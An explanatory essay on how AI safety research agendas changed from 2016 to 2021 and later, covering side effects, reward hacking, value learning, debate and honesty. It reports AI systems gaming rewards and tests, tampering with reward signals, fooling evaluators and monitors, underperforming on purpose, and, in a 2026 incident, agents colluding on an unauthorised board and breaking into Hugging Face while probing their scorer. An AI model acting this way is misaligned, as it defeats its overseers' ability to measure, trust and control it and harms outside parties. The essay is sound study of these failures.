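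Side effects have similarly come back with agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Krakovna and colleagues anticipated this in 2020 with the example of an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. In *OS-Harm* (2025), Thomas Kuntz, Agatha Duzan and colleagues tested computer-using agents on 150 tasks in programs such as email clients, browsers and code editors. Some tasks involve a malicious user or an outside attacker. The others are closest to accidents in the 2016 sense, because any harm comes from the agent's own misbehaviour. The agents, which ran on models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, occasionally took unsafe actions. Newer models have replaced these, so the result is better evidence that the problem exists outside gridworlds than of how common it is now.

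An impact penalty would be easier to apply to file changes than to sent emails. A program can copy the disk before the agent starts and compare the disk with that copy afterwards, which gives a usable do-nothing baseline for deleted or altered files. No such comparison can measure the effects of an email the agent has sent to a stranger, and restoring a backup can't undo them.

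## Reward hacking, proxy gaming and the learning of human values

Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), reward hacking changed least by 2021. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) renamed it proxy gaming and listed fewer remedies, but described the same failure. The bigger change was the addition of research on how machines could learn human values, act on them, and help people correct them.

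### Six causes

One could treat each case of reward hacking as a designer's blunder, with no lesson except to choose a better reward next time. Amodei and colleagues considered this view and disagreed. They thought faulty rewards arise from a few general causes, so that research on the causes could help with many cases at once. They described six:

- Partially observed goals: the cleaning robot can check its work only through its sensors, which is why switching off its vision pays.
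- Complicated systems: the more complex an agent and its available strategies, the more likely it is that some bug affects the reward. In principle, an agent playing Super Mario could run arbitrary code from inside the game.
- Abstract rewards: a reward for tidiness may need a neural network to recognise tidiness, and an odd arrangement of objects may fool the network.
- Goodhart's law: the amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, until the designers reward it for using bleach and it pours the bleach down the drain.
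- Feedback loops: once an advertising system enlarges popular ads, clicks no longer reveal which ads are useful.
- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent that can act on the world may tamper with it. A board-game player could interfere with the sensor that counts the score.

Researchers call it "wireheading" when an agent tampers with its reward. Amodei and colleagues thought wireheading was particularly hard to avoid. They considered it particularly worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

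When an agent can only partly observe its goal, there is in theory always a reward, defined on what the agent sees and does, that is equivalent to the true objective. But this reward often depends on long and complicated histories, which makes it too hard to use in practice.

The bleach example shows how a good proxy can fail. Suppose an office has six stains, and each takes one litre of bleach to remove. The designers value each removed stain at 3 points and subtract 1 point for each litre used. They can't easily measure stains, so they give the robot 1 point per litre used.

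| Litres used | Stains removed | Proxy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | −2 |

The proxy and the true score are perfectly correlated up to six litres of bleach, so designers who had only watched ordinary cleaning would have no reason to doubt the proxy. Beyond six litres, the robot can raise its reward only by wasting bleach. At 20 litres, its reward is the highest in the table, but the outcome is worse for the designers than having no robot.

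### The remedies of 2016

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten remedies but did not expect them to fully solve the problem. Some would make the reward harder to game. A second agent could search for situations that the first agent rates highly and a person would rate low, though the second agent would have to be more powerful than the first. Designers could also combine several rewards, for example by taking the lowest, but this fails if one trick works on all of them. A cap on the reward would discourage gambles on tiny chances of an enormous payoff, but it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, since seeing no dirt already earns the normal maximum.

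Other remedies would prevent the agent from tampering with its own reward. If the agent plans ahead, designers could base its reward on the future it predicts, so that a plan to overwrite the reward function would lower its reward before it carried the plan out. Designers could train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, but they would be unable to correct it later. They could also try to hide from the agent how its reward is produced, or isolate the reward with computer security methods.

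Trip wires have the more modest aim of detecting reward hacking rather than preventing it. Designers deliberately leave a tempting loophole, monitor it, and stop the agent if it exploits it. A capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat in some less obvious way.

Most work on reward hacking had been theoretical. Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments with richer versions of the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. They hoped researchers would build environments that provoke reward hacking and use them to test solutions.

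### From a boat race to learned rewards

Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gave the example that later papers cite most readily. An agent was learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race.

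The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

Leike and colleagues turned the race into one of their gridworlds, where an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much as going round the track. A second gridworld is a small delusion box. The agent should water tomatoes, which dry out at random, and it earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. If it steps onto a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered.

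Leike and colleagues admit that this may seem unfair to the agent. The bucket is a cheat, while a switch that turned on a sprinkler would be an ingenious solution, but nothing in the reward distinguishes them. The agent needs some other evidence of what its designers want. Leike and colleagues mention learning the reward from human preferences as one approach.

By April 2020, researchers had many more cases. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported a collection of around 60 in *Specification gaming*. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. In another, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

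A list like this doesn't show how often the problem occurs, because people collect the cases that amuse or alarm them. But the cases come from many tasks and research groups, which supports the claim that the causes are general. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues also explain why better algorithms might make the problem worse. A weak algorithm may end up with something close to the intended behaviour because it misses an intricate loophole that a stronger one would find. When the specification is right, the same ability to find unexpected solutions is useful. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, surprised experts with a pivotal move against Lee Sedol.

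Learning the reward from people does not remove the problem. In one example from the collection, a simulated hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator as if the hand were holding the object.

The clearest evidence before 2021 came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Amodei and Christiano, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, were co-authors.

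Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues then asked how hard one can push against such a reward. Their training objective already contained a brake:

reward = reward model's score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

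Both probabilities are for the summary being scored. The second term penalises the new model for drifting from the original, and a smaller β allows more drift. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers with different values of β, using an earlier version of their reward model, and had labellers judge the results. The summaries improved with a little optimisation, but with more, the labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

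This is the same problem as in the bleach table, except that the flawed reward was learned from people's choices instead of written as a formula. In ordinary use, the reward model agreed with labellers almost as often as they agreed with each other, but it still had faults that an optimiser could exploit, such as a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The learned reward was still a better target than ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of summary quality, because optimising for ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a lower quality.

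### Proxy gaming in 2021

A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated proxy gaming with the boat race and with the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led citizens to breed cobras for the money. The new name suits such cases better, because a proxy can mislead people and institutions as well as agents that receive rewards.

The remedies changed more than the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on progress in two other areas of their agenda, robustness and monitoring, and do not take up reward caps, planning ahead or hiding the reward from the agent.

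The robustness argument is that when a neural network supplies the reward, an optimiser can exploit the network's errors much as an attacker exploits adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want learned rewards to withstand adversarial inputs and want developers to test them regularly for loopholes. Amodei and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2016, but as one of six causes of reward hacking. The greater emphasis makes sense after the work on summarisation, in which the optimiser exploited the errors of a neural network that supplied the reward.

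Monitoring is mainly for catching models that game human approval by deception. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a model could do this without malice, because deception raises its score. They hope anomaly detectors would flag when a model states falsehoods or behaves unexpectedly, and help people decide when to stop it. The trip wires proposed in 2016 were an early form of this idea.

The 2021 paper does not resolve how developers should use a monitor's verdicts. If they use them to train the model, the verdicts become part of the objective, and training can reward the model for fooling the monitor just as it can for fooling a person. Using the verdicts only to raise an alarm reduces this pressure, but someone then has to respond in time.

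### Measurements from 2022

Steinhardt and Schulman, who had worked on both agendas, soon helped to measure how reward hacking grows as optimisation becomes stronger. Until then, most of the evidence had come from individual cases.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained each agent on a faulty reward and scored it on the true one. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

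In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep commutes short, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway from a side road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop the merging cars completely. This raised the average speed because highway cars greatly outnumbered merging ones, but it lengthened the average commute because the merging cars were stuck on the side road.

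The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Four of these involved what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, in which behaviour changes abruptly once the network passes a certain size. In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have given much warning.

The type of mistake seems to have mattered. Four of the proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of them led to a fall in the true reward. Another four measured something different from what the designer wanted, such as speed instead of commuting time, and three of them led to a fall. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern suggests that designers should worry more about what a reward measures than about its exact weights.

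Abrupt changes are a problem for monitoring, because a smooth trend in smaller models may not continue in larger ones. Pan and colleagues responded with a test for anomaly detectors, in which the detector is given a trusted agent of moderate ability and must detect whether another agent is behaving aberrantly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the experiment on summaries more exact in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against these proxies. Because the gold model could score every output, they could track the true score as it rose and then fell.

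They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other kind was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a simple formula for each:

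best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the score improves at first, β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it, and the original model scores 0. Both constants depend on the proxy model. This β is not the weight of the brake in the summarisation work.

For best-of-n, KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1 for the best of 6 answers, 2 for the best of 147 and 3 for the best of 22,000. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gold score is 0.6 for the best of 6, 0.4 for the best of 147 and −0.6 for the best of 22,000. With 22,000 answers, a user would do better to take the model's first answer than the chosen one, even though its proxy score is the highest of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly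 predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues observed that the true score fell while the proxy rose, which the simplest model of Goodhart's law does not explain. That model treats the proxy as the true score plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, about half of any gain in the proxy is real and the other half is luck. Under standard assumptions, noise alone can slow the true score's rise but never make it fall. So either the noise violates those assumptions, or the optimiser is reaching outputs on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

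Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the damage, which supports the hope in 2021 that better learned rewards would help. The penalty on drift used in the summarisation work did less than one might expect. In this experiment, it had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

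Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model optimised against the same proxy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, by contrast, greater model size made the cheating possible. These results need not conflict, because the experiments differ in many ways. The traffic agents learned from scratch, and a larger network could find a strategy that the smaller ones never found, whereas both language models could already write fluent answers of every kind. Neither study establishes a general law that bigger models hack more.

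The gold model is also only a network, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people. The overall shape probably does, since Stiennon and colleagues found it with human labellers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the shape is better established than the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data.

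Theoretical work from the same period suggests that a perfect proxy is unlikely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, also from 2022, calls a pair of rewards unhackable if no change in the agent's policy can improve one while worsening the other. If the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two is constant. Non-trivial unhackable pairs exist when the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies. This fits the bleach example, where the proxy was harmless as long as the robot could use no more than six litres.

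### Learning what people value

If every proxy fails under enough optimisation pressure, one response is to look for better proxies. Value learning, the first of the problems that Hendrycks and colleagues group with proxy gaming, aims to find them. For example, a model could learn what people find pleasant, or learn the law to understand justice. Hendrycks and colleagues also want models to recognise whether a moral question is clear-cut or contested.

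Machine ethics was new to the list, but Hendrycks and colleagues credit *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which they cite in a 2015 version, with having already identified it as an avenue for safety research. The narrower focus on accidents had left it out.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt had also worked on value learning before they put it on the agenda. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, a collection of written scenarios about justice, wellbeing, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. A model has to predict widely shared moral judgements about the scenarios, which requires some knowledge of how the world works as well as of what people approve of. The language models of the time showed a "promising but incomplete" ability to do this.

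One objection to ETHICS is that a model can predict moral judgements without acting on them. A con artist, for example, may predict very well what his victims would consider wrong. A high score therefore doesn't show how a model will behave, and a model that understands people's values better might also be better at manipulating them.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept the first part of this, but treat translating values into action as a separate problem. They note that computer vision had advanced a great deal without a matching improvement in robots. Wellbeing is also hard to optimise because what pleases people now is often bad for them later. A system would have to be judged over long periods, so developers could not test and correct it quickly. A system that breaks its objective into smaller goals may also end up pursuing those goals instead of the objective.

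*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), by Hendrycks, Steinhardt and several colleagues, tests moral behaviour in 25 text-based adventure games, with annotations marking what is right or wrong in them. The ordinary rewards in such games can encourage an agent to behave immorally. The team used a language model with some ethical knowledge to influence the choices of CALM, then a leading agent for text games. CALM behaved more morally and played no worse.

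This partly answers the objection by showing that, at least in text games, designers can use a model's moral knowledge to change an agent's behaviour without much loss in performance. It does not show that an agent with such knowledge would use it unprompted. The language model supplying the moral judgements is also a learned proxy. An agent under enough pressure to score well would have an incentive to find actions that this model wrongly judges innocent, which brings back the problem that value learning was supposed to relieve.

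*Safetywashing* (2024) also questions whether progress on safety benchmarks is progress in safety. If scores rise only because models become more capable, developers can present ordinary improvements as safety work. The paper considers familiar arguments about whether to pursue machine ethics, such as that morality varies between cultures or that survival should come first, and finds them of little help. It instead examines whether general capability determines the scores, and concludes that developers cannot misuse some areas of machine ethics in this way. This test is more useful than the general arguments, but a safe system may still need skills that come with capability.

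Value clarification, the last of the additions, concerns objectives that turn out to be wrong even though nobody has gamed them. Hendrycks and colleagues ask, for instance, how we should act if many people come to spend most of their time talking to compelling bots and little time talking to other humans. They want systems that can help answer such philosophical questions. A first step would be a model that does well in the philosophy olympiad, and a later model would estimate the outcome of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree.

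This is the least developed of the three proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest training models to predict a paper's impact on the literature as one way of judging philosophical work, even though in the same part of the paper they give academics who over-optimise citation measures as an example of proxy gaming.

### Cheating on evaluations in 2026

Reward hacking now affects the measurement of AI systems as well as their training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the estimated horizon is longer if attempts in which the model cheated count as successes than if they count as failures. METR does not regard the June figures as robust.

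A model that cheats on a test may or may not be able to do the task honestly, and a passing mark doesn't show which. Cheating therefore makes the test a less reliable proxy for ability.

A much more serious case followed between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

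METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Any account of motive here is an inference, but this one closely fits the 2016 description of environmental embedding. Some machine has to compute the score, and agents that can act widely enough may go looking for it. The 2016 example was a board-game player with access to a sensor, while in this case the search led the agents into another company's systems.

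The incident also tested the kind of protection that Hendrycks and colleagues had relied on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

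## Scalable oversight and honest model outputs

Most remedies for reward hacking require someone who can tell a good result from a bad one. Scalable oversight concerns tasks whose results take too long to evaluate often. Amodei and colleagues gave the office robot such an objective, based on how happy a user would be with its work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training attempt, so designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

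Evaluation can be difficult because training needs many judgements, even if each takes only seconds, or because a single judgement takes hours or requires expertise that the judge lacks. After 2016, researchers greatly reduced the number of judgements that training needs, but they made less progress on judgements that are hard to make.

### Rewards on a fraction of episodes

The main proposal in 2016 was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or episodes (complete attempts at a task), but its performance still depends on the reward from all of them.

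When an agent sees its reward on only some episodes, the simplest approach is to ignore the rest. If it sees rewards on 10% of episodes, it needs about ten times as many episodes to collect the same number of rewards as an agent that sees them all, so it learns slowly. A better agent would also use the other 90%. It could train a model to predict the missing rewards, or use those episodes to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, which requires no rewards.

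To predict rewards, the agent has to find proxies and learn when they are reliable. The office robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt is also a useful sign and is easier to check. Sweeping a mess under the rug breaks the connection between these signs and the real reward, so Amodei and colleagues expected a well-trained agent to avoid it. They also hoped that such an agent would communicate openly, since it benefits from any easily obtained information about how people will eventually judge its decisions.

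This depends on someone occasionally looking under the rug. Suppose the robot hides a mess in 10 of 1,000 episodes and people inspect a random 10% of episodes. On average they inspect one of the ten, but there is about a 35% chance that they inspect none. In that case, the robot has no evidence that visible dirt can be a misleading measure of how clean the room is.

With active queries, the agent chooses the episodes or steps on which it sees its reward, which might make better use of the inspections. An agent learning a video game could ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, and then ask about a bigger ship. It should keep both the number of questions and its total training time low.

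Amodei and colleagues proposed a simple first experiment, in which an agent learns to balance a pole or swing up a pendulum but receives rewards in only a random 10% of episodes. They thought it would quite likely learn nearly as fast as an agent rewarded in every episode. The next experiments would use Atari games, followed by tasks with more complex rewards, such as robot locomotion. In those tasks, a person might supply the rewards directly.

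"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also described two alternatives, one of which was distant supervision. In this approach, people give general information about a system's decisions instead of evaluating each one. For example, they might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write rules that each produce many unreliable labels. Most of this work used fixed collections of data, and extending it to agents, whose actions affect what they see next, was an open problem.

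In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Each agent rewards the ones below it for completing their assignments, so the sub-agents get frequent rewards even if people rarely evaluate the top-level agent. But a sub-agent may exploit the reward for its assignment, just as the top-level agent may exploit its own reward.

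### Learning from human preferences

A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid all the true rewards from their agents, rather than 90% of them. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each. As in the later work on Reddit summaries, a reward model learned to predict these choices and supplied the agent's reward, while the person kept comparing new clips.

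The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is:

probability = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

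The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. On simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, the agents received 5,500 comparisons and the results varied more. They matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but the agent that learned from people never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each experiment with people took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

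Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which nobody had written a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The experiments supported only some of the hopes of 2016. To choose useful queries, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. Collecting feedback throughout training mattered more. In one test on Pong, the researchers gave the reward model comparisons only from the start of training, using simulated answers based on the game's true score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

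The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The number of human judgements needed was therefore no longer a major obstacle for these tasks. But the method relied on people being able to judge the result, as anyone can with a backflip in a two-second clip, so it did little for tasks in which they cannot.

### Debate

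*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI agents on questions whose answers are hard for people to judge. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The debate is a zero-sum game. After training, users can take an agent's answer without holding the debate.

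The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, an agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. The judge only has to recognise a flaw in an argument once an opponent has pointed it out.

Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge may need to check. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to divide her total between the numbers up to 7 and those from 8 to 15. She says four and three. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second, and she divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and she says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. He challenges the last count, and she has to name either 14 or 15 as the prime. The judge checks that number, and Alice loses because it isn't prime. Four rounds settle a dispute about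 16 numbers, and 20 rounds would be enough for a million.

Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to calculations of manageable length could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. The result assumes perfect play and a judge that makes no mistakes, so it shows what the format could achieve in principle rather than what people would achieve with it.

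The experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network trained in advance, which saw only those few pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. In the main version, both had to commit to a digit at the start, and the program arguing for a wrong digit won if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge.

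| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins if the liar need not commit | Honest side's wins if both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge substantially. Requiring the lying debater to commit to an answer in advance accounted for most of the gain with four pixels and about half with six. But judging digits involves no prior opinions, and revealed pixels need no interpretation. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, because people tend to judge arguments by whether they already accept the conclusion. They suggested using several judges, training judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly.

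Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original debate framework covered only deterministic AI systems and assumed the honest debater could simulate them for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows much more slowly, even against a dishonest opponent that can use exponentially many.

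### Assistants that help with evaluation

Another approach gives the judge an assistant instead of an adversary. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. People first use a reward model to train an agent on tasks they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a more capable agent on harder tasks, and the process repeats.

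Suppose people want to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take too long, so assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants in the same way.

Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This seems reasonable for novels and research papers but fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to find. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to produce. The assistants also have to cover every important aspect of the task, because the new agent may handle anything they miss arbitrarily.

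Work from 2018 left open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. If each level preserved 95% of the correct judgements from the level below and no errors were corrected, about 81% would survive four levels. Training assistants to look for each other's mistakes might prevent that buildup, but the idea was only a suggestion at the time.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, in a team managed by Leike and Christiano, tried a version of this idea on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A fixed procedure divided each book into passages, and a model from the GPT-3 family summarised them. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose between two of the model's attempts, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on these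 preferences.

Labellers judging later stages saw summaries of the parts instead of the original text, so they never had to read the whole book. Without this division, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much. The model produced sensible summaries of books with hundreds of thousands of words, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context.

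These weaknesses are consistent with the method, which makes it easier to check what a summary includes than what it leaves out. If a chapter summary omits a clue, a labeller who reads only chapter summaries cannot notice that the book summary omits it too. But Wu and colleagues note that a person who doubts a statement can trace it back through the summaries to the original passage.

### InstructGPT

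The 2017 method reached commercial language models before debate or recursive assistance did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, first on human demonstrations of good answers and then with the 2017 method. For the second stage, labellers compared different answers that the model gave to the same user-submitted prompt.

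Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on human judgements therefore made the answers more useful than a hundredfold increase in size did. The larger InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3, so the difference comes from the extra training rather than a new design.

InstructGPT was a success for oversight in the sense that it needed few human judgements. It provided little evidence about tasks that labellers cannot judge, because they could read and compare most of its answers without help. A reward model trained on such comparisons can also be over-optimised, as the work on Reddit summaries found.

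### Human approval and honesty in 2021

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) has no heading for oversight, but its discussion of proxy gaming covers models that win human approval by deception. Hendrycks and colleagues cite debate, which was presented in 2018 as a way to train agents, as a possible way to check whether a model's assertions are true. They also cite systems that verify hard-to-check statements.

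The paper treats honest and truthful outputs as a new problem within monitoring. Truthful models make true statements, while honest models assert only what they believe. A model that repeats a popular myth is not truthful, but it is honest if it believes the myth and dishonest if it has learned the facts.

Honesty had little place in the 2016 list because the typical systems it covered did not make claims. A robot can mop a floor badly, and an image classifier can give the wrong label, but neither explains itself. A language model answers questions, describes its reasoning and expresses confidence, and people may rely on these statements when deciding whether to trust it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that language models of the time produced fluent explanations that were entirely made up, and gave different explanations when asked again.

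"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) calls for tests that catch models contradicting themselves, since a model that asserts both a claim and its denial cannot have asserted only what it believes. Testers can check for contradictions without knowing the right answer. But a consistent model can still be wrong or dishonest, and it is unclear what counts as a belief in a neural network. The paper asks researchers to define belief more precisely.

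### TruthfulQA and Codex

Training on text can itself lead a model to state falsehoods. A model trained to predict the next word scores better when it continues a document as a person would, and many documents repeat misconceptions. If people often write that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a model that imitates them well may say so too.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested whether language models answer truthfully, using 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better at other language tasks.

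The questions target misconceptions, so these figures do not measure how often a model tells the truth in ordinary conversation. The trend with size is more informative, because larger models should have given fewer false answers if the cause were a lack of knowledge. But larger models are also better at reproducing what people write, so Lin and colleagues expected training on objectives other than imitation to improve truthfulness more than making models larger would.

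Later models showed that the decline in truthfulness with size was a feature of models trained only to imitate text, not a general law about large models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the pretrained model did only slightly better on the benchmark than GPT-3.5, while the version trained further with human feedback did much better. However, TruthfulQA covers misconceptions that its makers could identify, so a better score does not show that a model is truthful about matters its evaluators cannot check.

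A different failure is that a model may give worse answers than it is capable of giving. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2021 paper on Codex, a model that OpenAI trained to write computer programs, for this finding. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when the prompt was clean. The gap remained when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code, and it was wider for larger models.

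Imitation also explains this, because buggy code tends to appear near other buggy code. Codex need not have intended to deceive. The result still matters for oversight, because a model that gives a poor answer may be able to give a good one. It also helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues classed honesty under monitoring, since people who inspect a model need its outputs to reflect what it can do.

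### Absorbed or neglected?

One explanation for the missing heading is that the 2021 paper absorbed scalable oversight into other problems. Its suggestions on debate and on verifying difficult statements address hard judgements, and honest models would reduce the need for such judgements because people could rely more on a model's own account of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss the 2018 reward modelling agenda as related work. By 2021, the experiments on preferences had made the original problem, which involved many easy judgements, much less pressing.

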